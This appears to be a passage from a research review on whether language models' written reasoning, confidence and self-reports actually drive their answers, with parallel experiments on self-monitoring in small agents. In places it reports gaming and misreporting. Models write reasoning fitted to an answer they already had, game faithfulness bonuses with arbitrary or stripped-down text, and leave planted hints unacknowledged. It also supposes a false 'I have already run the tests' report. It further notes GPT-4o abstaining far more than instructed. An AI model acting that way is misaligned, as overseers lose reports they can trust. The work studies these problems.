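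Reinforcement learning doesn't make the reasoning correct, however. In one published example, the problem was to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which is the wrong shape but also has an area of 4.5. The model may have been lucky, or it may have found a calculation to fit an answer it already had. The answer earns the full outcome reward in both cases.

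### Showing the model how to reason first

A model may fail to use written reasoning because it never writes any worth using. The researchers tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers. They then ran reinforcement learning as before.

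| Worked solutions used | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two worked solutions made a difference, and both scores kept rising during reinforcement learning instead of collapsing. Accuracy leveled off at around 30 percent without worked solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with larger numbers of them. The same outcome reward had opposite effects on the reasoning, depending on what the model wrote when training began. This is what we should expect if training can only reinforce text that the model already produces. The solutions also taught the model how to do the tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from greater dependence on the text.

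### Rewarding dependence directly

Developers can also add CIR to the reward:

reward = outcome + β × CIR

*Outcome Rewards* reports that adding a CIR bonus to the outcome reward, with β = 1, raised both CIR and SR while accuracy stayed about the same. An SR bonus also raised both scores. Neither bonus reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was near zero.

The formula gives the bonus whether or not the answer is right, and some of the resulting text is strange. When asked how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, a model trained with the CIR bonus wrote two lists of arbitrary three-digit numbers and answered 557, which is in neither list. An answer like this could well get a high CIR, because nothing in the question would lead the model to 557 if the reasoning stopped early.

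Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a similar problem even when only correct answers could earn the bonus. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others.

| Reward | Average length in tokens | Informative steps | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1,890 | 52% | 41.8% |
| Outcome plus CIR | 316 | 31% | 34.2% |
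| Outcome plus shuffling score | 1,762 | 54% | 46.8% |

Before training, accuracy on the new puzzles was 37.0 percent, so the CIR bonus left the model worse at them than when it started. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model can raise CIR by leaving useful information out of its reasoning, since its answer is then closer to a guess and changes more easily wherever the text is cut. On the puzzles used in training, the bonus lowered accuracy by only 2 points. That may be why the earlier experiments, which measured accuracy on the trained tasks, found no real drop.

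The shuffling score in the last row, their alternative, measures how much less likely the original answer becomes when the lines of the reasoning are reordered. Models trained with it also more often acknowledged using a hint planted in the question, such as a note that a Stanford professor gives the answer as 32. When such a hint changed their answer, they acknowledged it 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 18.8 percent after outcome-only training.

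But the probabilities in this score come from a frozen copy of the model from before training. The reward therefore favors text whose order affects the old model's probabilities, which is only indirect evidence that the trained model depends on it. The trained models also followed misleading hints more often and declined fewer unanswerable questions.

Other attempts have been less successful. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded an action-choosing model when its actions depended on its written reasoning, but even the measure of dependence used in the reward did not improve. The paper's explanation is that altering the reasoning mostly disrupts its format, so a model can earn the reward by needing some reasoning to be present, regardless of its content. Results varied more across three random seeds of the accuracy-only training than they did when the reward changed, which is a reason to distrust small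 gains from single runs.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training could raise correctness or a faithfulness score by rewarding that measure alone. When training rewarded both equally, the rewards seemed to cancel out, and the model learned little.

### Scoring one step at a time

A single score for a whole chain of thought hides differences between its sentences. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed a True Thinking Score for each step in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and record its confidence in the answer it originally gave after the full reasoning. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too.

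Let y be the model's original answer, s the step as written and s′ the altered step. The score combines two differences:

necessity = P(y | earlier steps intact, s) − P(y | earlier steps intact, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | earlier steps altered, s) − P(y | earlier steps altered, s′)

True Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The score ignores the signs because a step that leads the model astray is still a step the model uses.

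Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pens and sends back 15 pens. The model writes "12 × 8 = 96", then "96 − 15 = 81", and answers 81. We want to score the subtraction.

| Earlier step | Confidence in 81 with "96 − 15 = 81" | Confidence in 81 with "97 − 13 = 84" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 12 × 8 = 98 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The score is ½ (0.08 + 0.70) = 0.39. The model can redo the subtraction while the correct 96 is still visible, so corrupting the step has little effect on the answer. But the answer depends heavily on the step once the 96 is removed. A test of necessity alone would have missed most of this dependence.

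Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and they were mixed with high-scoring steps throughout the text.

Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one case, a Nemotron model simplified an expression to cot x and then wrote a line beginning "Check:". The researchers changed the numbers in that line, which made the check fail, but the model's confidence in cot x moved by less than one part in a hundred billion.

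This shows that the check had no effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. If the model had been allowed to continue, it might have noticed that the two sides no longer matched and rechecked its work. The test prevents this rechecking, which is the main way a failed check would normally affect the answer.

Experiments that removed steps give some independent support for the score. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains of thought. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent while its reasoning shrank by about a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 66 percent, but that is the share that remained.

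### Making a model use or ignore a step

The same researchers looked for an internal difference between steps a model uses and steps it ignores. They averaged the activations at high-scoring steps, subtracted the average at low-scoring steps, and used the result as a steering vector.

They first took cases where a model answered correctly despite a corrupted step. Adding the vector at that step should make the model follow the error. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, this made 55 percent of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4 percent for a random vector of the same size. In a Llama model, it made only 17.6 percent wrong, and increasing attention to the step worked better.

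Subtracting the vector should do the reverse and make a model ignore an error that had misled it. This corrected 55.7 percent of Qwen's wrong answers, but subtracting a random vector corrected 26.9 percent. With Nemotron on harder problems, the figures were 91.2 and 76.5 percent. A good part of this effect therefore comes from disturbing the step in any way. All these figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.

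The vector also worked on some decorative checks. When a model had written a correct check but followed an earlier error, steering at the check recovered the right answer up to 51 percent of the time.

The text was the same with and without steering, so whether a sentence affects the answer depends on the model's internal state when it reads the sentence as well as on the wording.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had less success. They steered a Gemma 2 model along a single direction that predicted whether it would follow a planted error. In the 726 cases where the model had ignored the error, this never changed what it did. Steering along eight directions at once stopped the model from following the error in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed it. Zhao and colleagues steered one step and then demanded an answer, whereas Jia and Mu steered throughout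 the rest of the text and let the model finish its reasoning, which gave it more chances to return to what it would otherwise have done.

### Harder tasks and larger models

The serial-depth results imply that models should depend more on written reasoning as tasks get harder. Jia and Mu tested this by changing one step of a model's written reasoning, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. When they changed a number or operation, Gemma 2 gave a wrong final answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics and 64.5 percent on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. When they planted false statements in general-knowledge questions' reasoning, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in a subject called global facts.

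Here "harder" means harder for the model being tested. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on the same tasks, followed planted errors more often. The exact rates are less certain than the trend. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of a random sample, compared with 44 percent under the paper's own labels.

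A model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 rarely followed errors planted in its written reasoning, even on tasks where its accuracy was poor. It may have ignored the reasoning, or read it carefully enough to catch the mistake. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which, because an automated judge labeled between 4 and 89 percent of these cases as ignoring the error, depending on the judge's instructions. If the model did catch the mistake, the altered step affected what it wrote next without changing its answer.

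In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict its final answer partway through its reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before anyone could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the activations and the text at closer to the same time, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model settled on answers earliest.

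Even when written reasoning affects a model's answer, some of it may have no effect. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only cases where reasoning had clearly changed the model's answer or greatly raised its confidence. In these cases, the answer usually settled at a single sentence. That sentence came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the text for a Gemma 4 model, and 43 to 68 percent of the way through for GPT-OSS-20B. The models kept hedging and rechecking after that point, which the paper calls epiphenomenal reasoning.

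That name is too strong, because text after the settling point normally doesn't change the answer but can if enough of it is altered. When the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers after that point, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer 95 percent of the time. When they changed half, it kept its answer only 72 percent of the time. Changing a fifth or half of the numbers before the settling point had a larger effect, and the model kept its answer 61 and 27 percent of the time. But in that test the researchers had also removed everything after the settling point, so the model had no intact copy of its work to use. In the other test it did.

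Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. On grade-school mathematics, this changed the answer 88 percent of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and more than 90 percent of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the higher rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

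The comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways and companies don't publish their full training methods. The two DeepSeek models learned from R1's written reasoning, so imitation could explain their results equally well. Some of the paper's other measurements look unreliable. It reports that Kimi-K2.5 got 3 percent of two-way sentiment questions right without reasoning, when guessing would get about half right, so the test probably failed to elicit or read its answers. The 40-puzzle experiment used smaller models, but it compared each model before and after training, so it is better evidence of what reinforcement learning does.

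### What these tests can miss

Most of these tests change one thing and check whether the answer changes, so they tend to miss reasoning that is useful but redundant. If a model writes "96 pens" on three lines and can use any of them, altering one line won't change the answer, although altering all three would. The sufficiency term in the True Thinking Score catches some of these cases by altering the earlier lines as well, but it doesn't help when the model could easily recompute the number from the question.

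Truncating the reasoning removes both the words and the computation that the model performs at those positions, which can be useful even if the words are not. A high CIR therefore doesn't prove that the content of the reasoning matters. Comparing the reasoning with different text of the same length would be closer to the earlier definition of a causally effective report.

A third approach lets the model continue in its own words. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, meaning how much writing that step changes the chance of success:

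advantage(s, r) = Q(s, r) − V(s)

The advantage of a step r is Q(s, r) − V(s), where V(s) is the model's chance of success when it continues from the text so far, s, and Q(s, r) is its chance after it also writes r. Success can mean reaching the correct answer or reaching the answer the model originally gave. If the model reaches the correct answer 60 percent of the time from s and 75 percent of the time after writing r, the advantage is 0.15.

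When correctness is the measure, this quantity also determines whether an outcome reward makes a step more common. Like the reward, it would give a redundant step no credit. A failed check would count as important if it led the model to go back and correct itself. The drawback is the amount of compute needed, because each step requires many complete continuations.

### From reasoning steps to self-reports

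The experiments support the prediction that an outcome reward makes a model's written text affect its answers mainly when using the text increases the reward. The same should hold for self-reports such as "I'm not sure about this". For the reasons given earlier, such a sentence is probably redundant more often than a line of arithmetic, but none of these experiments compared the two.

These tests need adapting for self-reports such as "I'm not sure", which have no numbers to change. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues deleted sentences without numbers, but this doesn't separate the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of having a sentence there. For commonsense questions, they had another model rewrite the step, for example by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". A test of self-reports could replace "not sure" with "sure" in the same way. It should then measure whether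 the model checks its work, looks something up or asks for help, because a report of doubt could change all of these without changing the model's immediate answer.

The closest thing to self-reports in these studies is language that expresses second thoughts, such as "wait", or a sudden realization. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues found these expressions in 2.0 percent of steps when the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout, and in 4.5 percent of steps otherwise. Their frequency is therefore related to the model's uncertainty over a question as a whole. But they did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction, so the results don't show whether they caused the changes. Together with the decorative checks, this suggests that a statement of doubt can reflect real uncertainty and still have no effect on the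 answer.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that reasoning can strongly influence an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. A reward for causal importance would therefore favor influential self-reports whether or not they were true. For example, it would favor a false "I have already run the tests" if that report made the model skip them.

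## Removing and rewiring self-monitoring in small trained agents

It would be very expensive to retrain a large language model without access to its own self-reports to see what they contribute. Small agents have so few weights that researchers can retrain them dozens of times with a self-monitoring module removed, moved or replaced. These agents don't write sentences about themselves, but they have self-monitoring signals, such as a number that represents confidence.

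### A predator-prey agent with three monitors

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) built an agent that lives on a ring with five food sources and two predators. It gains a reward of 1 for food and loses 5 when a predator catches it. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays still. The agent has three groups of recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next. The groups work at fast, medium and slow speeds and exchange information through a shared workspace.

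Three modules monitor these units:

- A metacognition module produces a confidence score between 0 and 1. It also measures surprise, which is how far the agent's internal state differs from the module's prediction one step earlier.
- A self-model predicts the agent's internal state five steps ahead.
- A duration module estimates how much is happening and adjusts how much weight training gives to later rewards.

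Xie connected the self-monitoring modules to the agent in two ways. In the add-on design, their outputs return to the agent as extra inputs, which it can use or ignore. In the on-path design, each output has a fixed function: confidence sets how strongly training encourages exploration, surprise triggers the exchange of information through the workspace, and the self-model's predictions go directly into the layers that choose the action.

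Xie trained 20 agents of each kind from different random starting weights, in a stable environment and a changing one. In the changing environment, predators switch between aggressive and passive phases, 30 percent of the food is poisonous but looks the same as the rest, and the agent's observations are noisy. The score is the number of food items eaten per death over the whole training run. These are the averages for runs of 50,000 steps:

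| Agent | Stable environment | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on monitoring | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| On-path monitoring | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| No monitoring | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Larger network without monitoring | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Monitoring modules trained on random targets | 1.21 | 0.98 |

Agents with self-monitoring showed no advantage over agents without it. In the changing environment, the on-path agents scored 0.15 standard deviations above agents without modules (p = 0.67), a difference that chance could easily produce. In shorter runs of 10,000 steps, the on-path agents scored lower, at 0.84 compared with 0.90 for agents without monitoring.

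The on-path agents outscored the add-on agents by 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.06) and did better in 13 of the 20 pairs. But the add-on agents had scored 0.49 standard deviations below agents with no monitoring (p = 0.14), so the on-path design may only have avoided some harm from the add-on modules. The on-path design also doubles the number of inputs to the layers that choose the action, which could improve scores regardless of what those inputs contain.

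The larger network has about as many weights as the agents with modules, but uses them for ordinary units. It scored 0.27 standard deviations above the on-path agents (p = 0.40). The published averages and spreads imply that it scored about 0.89 standard deviations above the add-on agents, with p around 0.01 before correcting for multiple comparisons. Ordinary units were therefore probably a better use of the weights than add-on monitors for this task.

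### Why the confidence signal stayed flat

In the add-on agents, confidence hardly varied. In one agent that Xie examined closely, it averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps, and the standard deviation stayed below 0.006 in every agent. When Xie changed the confidence signal by 0.5, half its full range, the agent's action probabilities shifted by a KL divergence of less than 10⁻⁵ on average. The test reran only the layers that choose the action, so it could miss effects that build up over later steps, but an agent cannot use a nearly constant signal to decide when to be careful.

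The gradient argument predicts this result. The module's auxiliary loss, a training loss separate from the reward, scored only the prediction behind the surprise signal and did not compare confidence with how well the agent was doing. Confidence could therefore improve only through its effect on reward, so it could get stuck like the ignored report in the search example.

Short training may also be part of the explanation. The agents updated their weights once every 50 steps, so a run of 10,000 steps contains only 200 updates. The output function that produces the confidence score gives about 0.5 when its input is near zero, as it often is in an untrained network. Xie describes the signal as collapsing, but since it averaged 0.47, it may never have varied much.

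In the modules with their own losses, errors in predicting the agent's internal state fell during training, and the self-model correctly learned that the slow units were easier to predict than the fast ones. The add-on agents still did no better than agents without modules. Xie attributes this to redundancy, since the modules compute their outputs from the agent's internal state, which the agent can already use directly.

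The on-path design prevents the agent from ignoring the signals, but it doesn't fully test whether reward would make them useful. Confidence enters only the training loss, so changing it during a run would not change the next action through this route. The self-model's predictions do influence the next action, and they seem to account for most of the gain over the add-on design. Agents with only this connection scored 1.04, versus 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone. But Xie blocked the gradient from the action layers to those predictions, so the agent could learn from reward to use a prediction of its future state, but reward could not make the prediction itself more useful.

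### Removing a self-model without affecting the task

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) removed a self-model from agents that had already learned a task. Each agent moves around a small grid, sees a faint cue of one of two types, and goes to one of two zones to show which type it saw. On half the trials, it then gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a bet that its answer is right, which wins or loses a point, and a lower score counts as declining to bet.

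The measure of confidence is type-2 AUROC, the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen trial it got right than on one it got wrong. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

These are averages over 20 agents. After the removal, every agent gave nearly the same confidence on every trial, about 0.54. Phua compares this to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

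The wiring largely guaranteed both results. The confidence output read only from the self-model, so it could no longer vary once the self-model was removed. The layers that chose the answer read from a shared workspace and bypassed the self-model, so removing it could hardly affect accuracy. The experiment shows that a network can have informative confidence that doesn't affect its choices, but it doesn't show that training would produce this arrangement if the wiring allowed others.

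Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that already had the solution, and trained the confidence output on labels marking whether the agent's own intended answer was correct. The points for betting were not used in this training, so reward did not shape the confidence signal. Phua leaves open whether agents could learn well-calibrated confidence from reward alone. In Xie's add-on agents, which had no such labels, confidence stayed flat.

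In another test, Phua emptied the workspace but left the self-model in place, and AUROC fell to 0.49, about chance. The self-model's confidence therefore depended on the state it was monitoring, even though the agent's answers did not depend on the self-model.

In a later experiment, the layers that chose the action could read from the self-model. The agents had to remember two cues and report them after a delay, while Phua added random noise to the workspace that stored them. Agents with a workspace but no self-model fell to 75 percent accuracy when the noise reached about 4 percent of the signal's size. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80 percent accuracy at 50 percent noise.

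In a control experiment, Phua turned the self-model off and let the action layers read the workspace directly. The agents were still robust, so their robustness did not depend on reading the self-model while acting. The extra training for the confidence output may have changed weights that the rest of the network also uses, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. In a smaller test with five agents per design, replacing the self-model with a plain compressing layer gave no protection against the noise.

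### When an agent benefits from a model of its attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested the idea in a simple video game. The agent has to use a paddle to catch a ball that falls through a 10-by-10 pixel grid. Random noise turns half of the pixels black at each step, except inside a 3-by-3 spotlight that the agent can move. The agent must keep the spotlight on the ball to see it clearly.

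The agent also received a second grid, its attention schema, which showed only the spotlight's current position. The researchers built the schema in rather than leaving the agent to learn it. Agents with the schema scored about 3.5 out of a possible 5 points for keeping the spotlight on the ball, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers blanked the second grid after training. Agents trained without the schema scored only about 0.4 points after 150,000 games.

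In principle the schema was redundant, because the spotlight appeared in the main picture as a patch without noise, and the agent remembered every earlier picture in the game. But its small network learned far less when it had to find the patch itself. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or much longer training might have closed the gap.

This experiment is good evidence that reward can teach an agent to use accurate information about its own attention, but it doesn't show that reward would produce such information. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would. They gave the agent a black square that it could move on the second grid. The square started at the spotlight's position, but then the agent controlled the two separately and got no reward for keeping them together. Unlike the earlier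 agent, this one had no memory of previous steps.

The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its spotlight. These are its scores with the noise at 50 percent:

| The square | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent learned to move it | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
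| Absent throughout training | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Built to copy the spotlight exactly | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The test with random moves is the fairest, because the trained agent had never encountered a missing square and could have been confused simply by the novelty. A randomly moving square looks normal but is a much poorer guide to the spotlight. The large drop in both scores shows that the signal was causally effective, and this time reward alone had produced it.

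The square showed the spotlight's position only imperfectly. A separate network could identify that position 60 percent of the time from the picture, 61 percent from the square, and 81 percent from both, so the square supplied some information that the picture lacked. The agent did as well with these partial hints as with an exact copy of the spotlight. Reward favored a self-monitoring signal that was accurate enough for the task, but created no pressure to make it more accurate.

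The square works much like the notes a language model leaves for its next session. Without a memory, the agent can pass information to its next step only by changing something it will see at that step. The square is one of the few things it can change.

Piefke and colleagues also trained agents at other noise levels. Moving the square at random lowered the agents' scores most at intermediate levels, where the spotlight was hard to locate in the picture. It hardly affected scores at the highest level, where every pixel outside the spotlight is black and the spotlight is therefore obvious.

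Even at that level, the square's learned movements revealed more about the spotlight than random movements did, although this signal served almost no function. One explanation is that the movements of the square and the spotlight have a common cause, as with Lowe and colleagues' agents, because the same network chooses both. However, each noise level had only one trained agent, so the smaller differences between levels may not be reliable.

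### Attention schemas in transformers

Later studies added attention schemas to transformers, in which attention determines how much each part of the input influences the others. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify pictures. Some also had to predict their own attention and could switch parts of it off. Adding this schema did not improve classification (p = 0.73).

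It did make a difference to other networks. The researchers recorded each network's attention patterns, scrambled half of them, and trained a second network to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Network that produced the patterns | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

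The schema mainly made a network's attention easier for others to read. In a cooperative game, pairs of networks colored in a picture and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. The earlier *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) also found preliminary evidence that attention schemas help agents coordinate.

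Here, the benefit came from being predictable to a partner, because each network had to anticipate what the other would do. But something other than self-prediction may have made the attention patterns readable. Only networks with a schema could set parts of their attention to zero, and sparser patterns may be easier to tell from scrambled ones. Testing a network that could switch off parts of its attention without predicting that attention would separate the two explanations.

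Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put the schema into the attention calculation. Their module compresses each attention pattern into entries from a learned list, reconstructs the pattern from those entries, and adds the result to the original. They report higher accuracy and faster learning on image and text tasks. Because the module keeps the original pattern, the network can partly bypass the schema. The module also adds weights and filters out detail, either of which could improve performance without self-monitoring.

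### A self-model that works only during training

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. The combined loss was

loss = w_c × classification loss + (w_s / n) Σ (â_i − a_i)²

where a_i is one of the n activations to predict, â_i is the network's prediction of it, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Nothing in the network reads the predictions, so as signals they are completely decorative.

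They can still influence what the network learns, because both the predictions (â) and the activations (a) depend on its weights. Gradient descent can reduce the error by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. If an activation varies less, for example, even a crude prediction of it will be close.

The networks became simpler. The weights in the final layer clustered more closely around zero, and an estimate of how many parameters the solution effectively uses fell. In most cases, these changes were larger when self-prediction counted for more in training. The researchers removed the prediction outputs before measuring, so the simplification was in the rest of the network.

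Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, although it rose a little on film reviews. In the smallest digit networks, weighting self-prediction too heavily ruined classification. The comparison networks had no additional task, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-prediction simplifies a network more than predicting something else would. In the digit networks, the prediction layer received as input the same activations it had to predict, so it could have solved the task by copying them.

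A self-model can therefore affect a model's behavior through the weights, even if the trained model never uses the self-model's output. Deleting that output after training would not reveal this effect, so researchers have to train the network again without the self-prediction task to find it. The effect is not always good, since similar prediction losses brought no benefit in Xie's agents and may have done some harm.

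### Placement, redundancy and difficulty

Xie concludes that self-monitoring belongs on the decision pathway rather than beside it. But a signal on the pathway can affect behavior without being useful, and Xie's agents with monitoring on the pathway did no better than agents without monitoring. Designers also don't have to fix the placement in advance, since Piefke and colleagues' agent could have ignored its square but learned to rely on it.

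These two results probably differ because of what each signal added. Xie's modules summarized internal states that the agent could already read. The square gave its agent information about the spotlight that the agent could not reliably get from the picture and had no memory to store. Wilterson and Graziano's schema is an intermediate case, because the information was in the picture but their network had trouble extracting it. A signal that is redundant in principle can still be worth using if it is hard to recompute.

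Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, compared a network's self-model with a direct record of its earlier trials. The network disabled or replaced some of its own parts, recorded what happened, and learned a self-model that predicted the effects of changes it had not tried. It then used those predictions to choose how to reorganize itself. Its regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available, was 0.26, compared with 0.38 when it chose at random. But the self-model did not significantly outperform the record of earlier trials. The predictions therefore contained useful information, but the network could have chosen nearly as well without a self-model.

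Task difficulty matters too, but only some kinds make self-monitoring useful. Xie's changing environment was hard because of poisoned food, unpredictable predators and noisy observations, none of which made the agent's internal state harder for the agent to read. In the ball game at intermediate noise, agents had trouble finding their own spotlight. They needed about 5,000 to 11,500 rounds of training to master the game, compared with 379 without noise and 222 at the highest noise level.

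*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found a similar pattern for hidden states of a task, such as a running count. Adding a loss for predicting the true state barely helped on simple tasks, where agents had already learned to track it from reward. It helped more on complex tasks and with a weaker training algorithm. In one harder task, a loss for predicting a related signal raised reward from 0.90 to 0.93 under familiar conditions and from 0.61 to 0.80 under unfamiliar ones. Testing only under training conditions can therefore underestimate how much such a loss helps.

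A language model's confidence seems closer to Xie's case than to the ball game, because later positions can usually read the activations it is based on. The small agents can't show how often that information would be hard for a language model to recompute, and they weren't pretrained on human expressions of confidence.

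## Whether language models act on their own confidence

Training on reward alone left some small agents with a flat, useless confidence signal. Large language models start from a better position because they already assign different probabilities to right and wrong answers. Researchers have mostly tested whether models use such signals by studying abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question. A model that acts on its confidence should abstain more often when its confidence is low.

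*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested in four phases whether four language models act on their own confidence. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and none of them wrote a chain of thought.

### Predicting when a model will abstain

In phase 1, the models answered 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had four options, and the models could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to the option it chose. They then used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to roughly match the model's accuracy, and called the result calibrated confidence.

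Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. It answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question.

The researchers then used phase 1 confidence, C, to predict phase 2 abstention:

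P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C C + other predictors)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other predictors were the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and ten numbers summarizing its meaning. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. The researchers estimated that the model abstained half the time when its confidence was 77 percent. The published coefficients for confidence alone give about 56 percent, so the threshold depends heavily on what else the regression includes.

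Confidence was the best predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.106. Adding all the other predictors raised it only to 0.139.

### Steering abstention

Phase 3 tested causation in Gemma 3 27B. For each phase 2 question that the model had answered correctly, the researchers calculated a margin:

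m = (highest probability of any answer) − (probability of abstaining)

They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on 25 questions with small margins from those on 25 questions with large margins. They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma worked through 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of them. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 percent at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7 percent at the high-confidence extreme, as we would expect if it was attempting more questions that it didn't know.

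A mediation analysis then estimated how steering produced this effect. Changes in confidence, measured by the change in the margin, accounted for 67.1 percent of the total effect. Changes in the decision rule, measured by the change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence, accounted for 26.2 percent. A remaining direct effect equaled another 39 percent of the total. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because effects are not simply additive in a logistic model.

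### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the instructions told the model to estimate silently how likely it was to be right, answer if the estimate was above a threshold T, and abstain otherwise. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 percent. In GPT-4o, the threshold and phase 1 confidence had effects of about the same size. The fitted rule for when it abstained half the time was roughly

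T = 1.80 C − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would have T = C. At 80 percent confidence, GPT-4o reached the halfway point at a threshold of only 46 percent, so it was far more cautious than the instructions required.

| Model | Abstention rate in phase 2 | Weight on its own confidence in phase 4 | Threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident |
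|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | 67% |

Gemma rarely abstained under the original instructions, even at high thresholds. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100 percent. Gemma's row therefore shows what the model can do with favorable wording.

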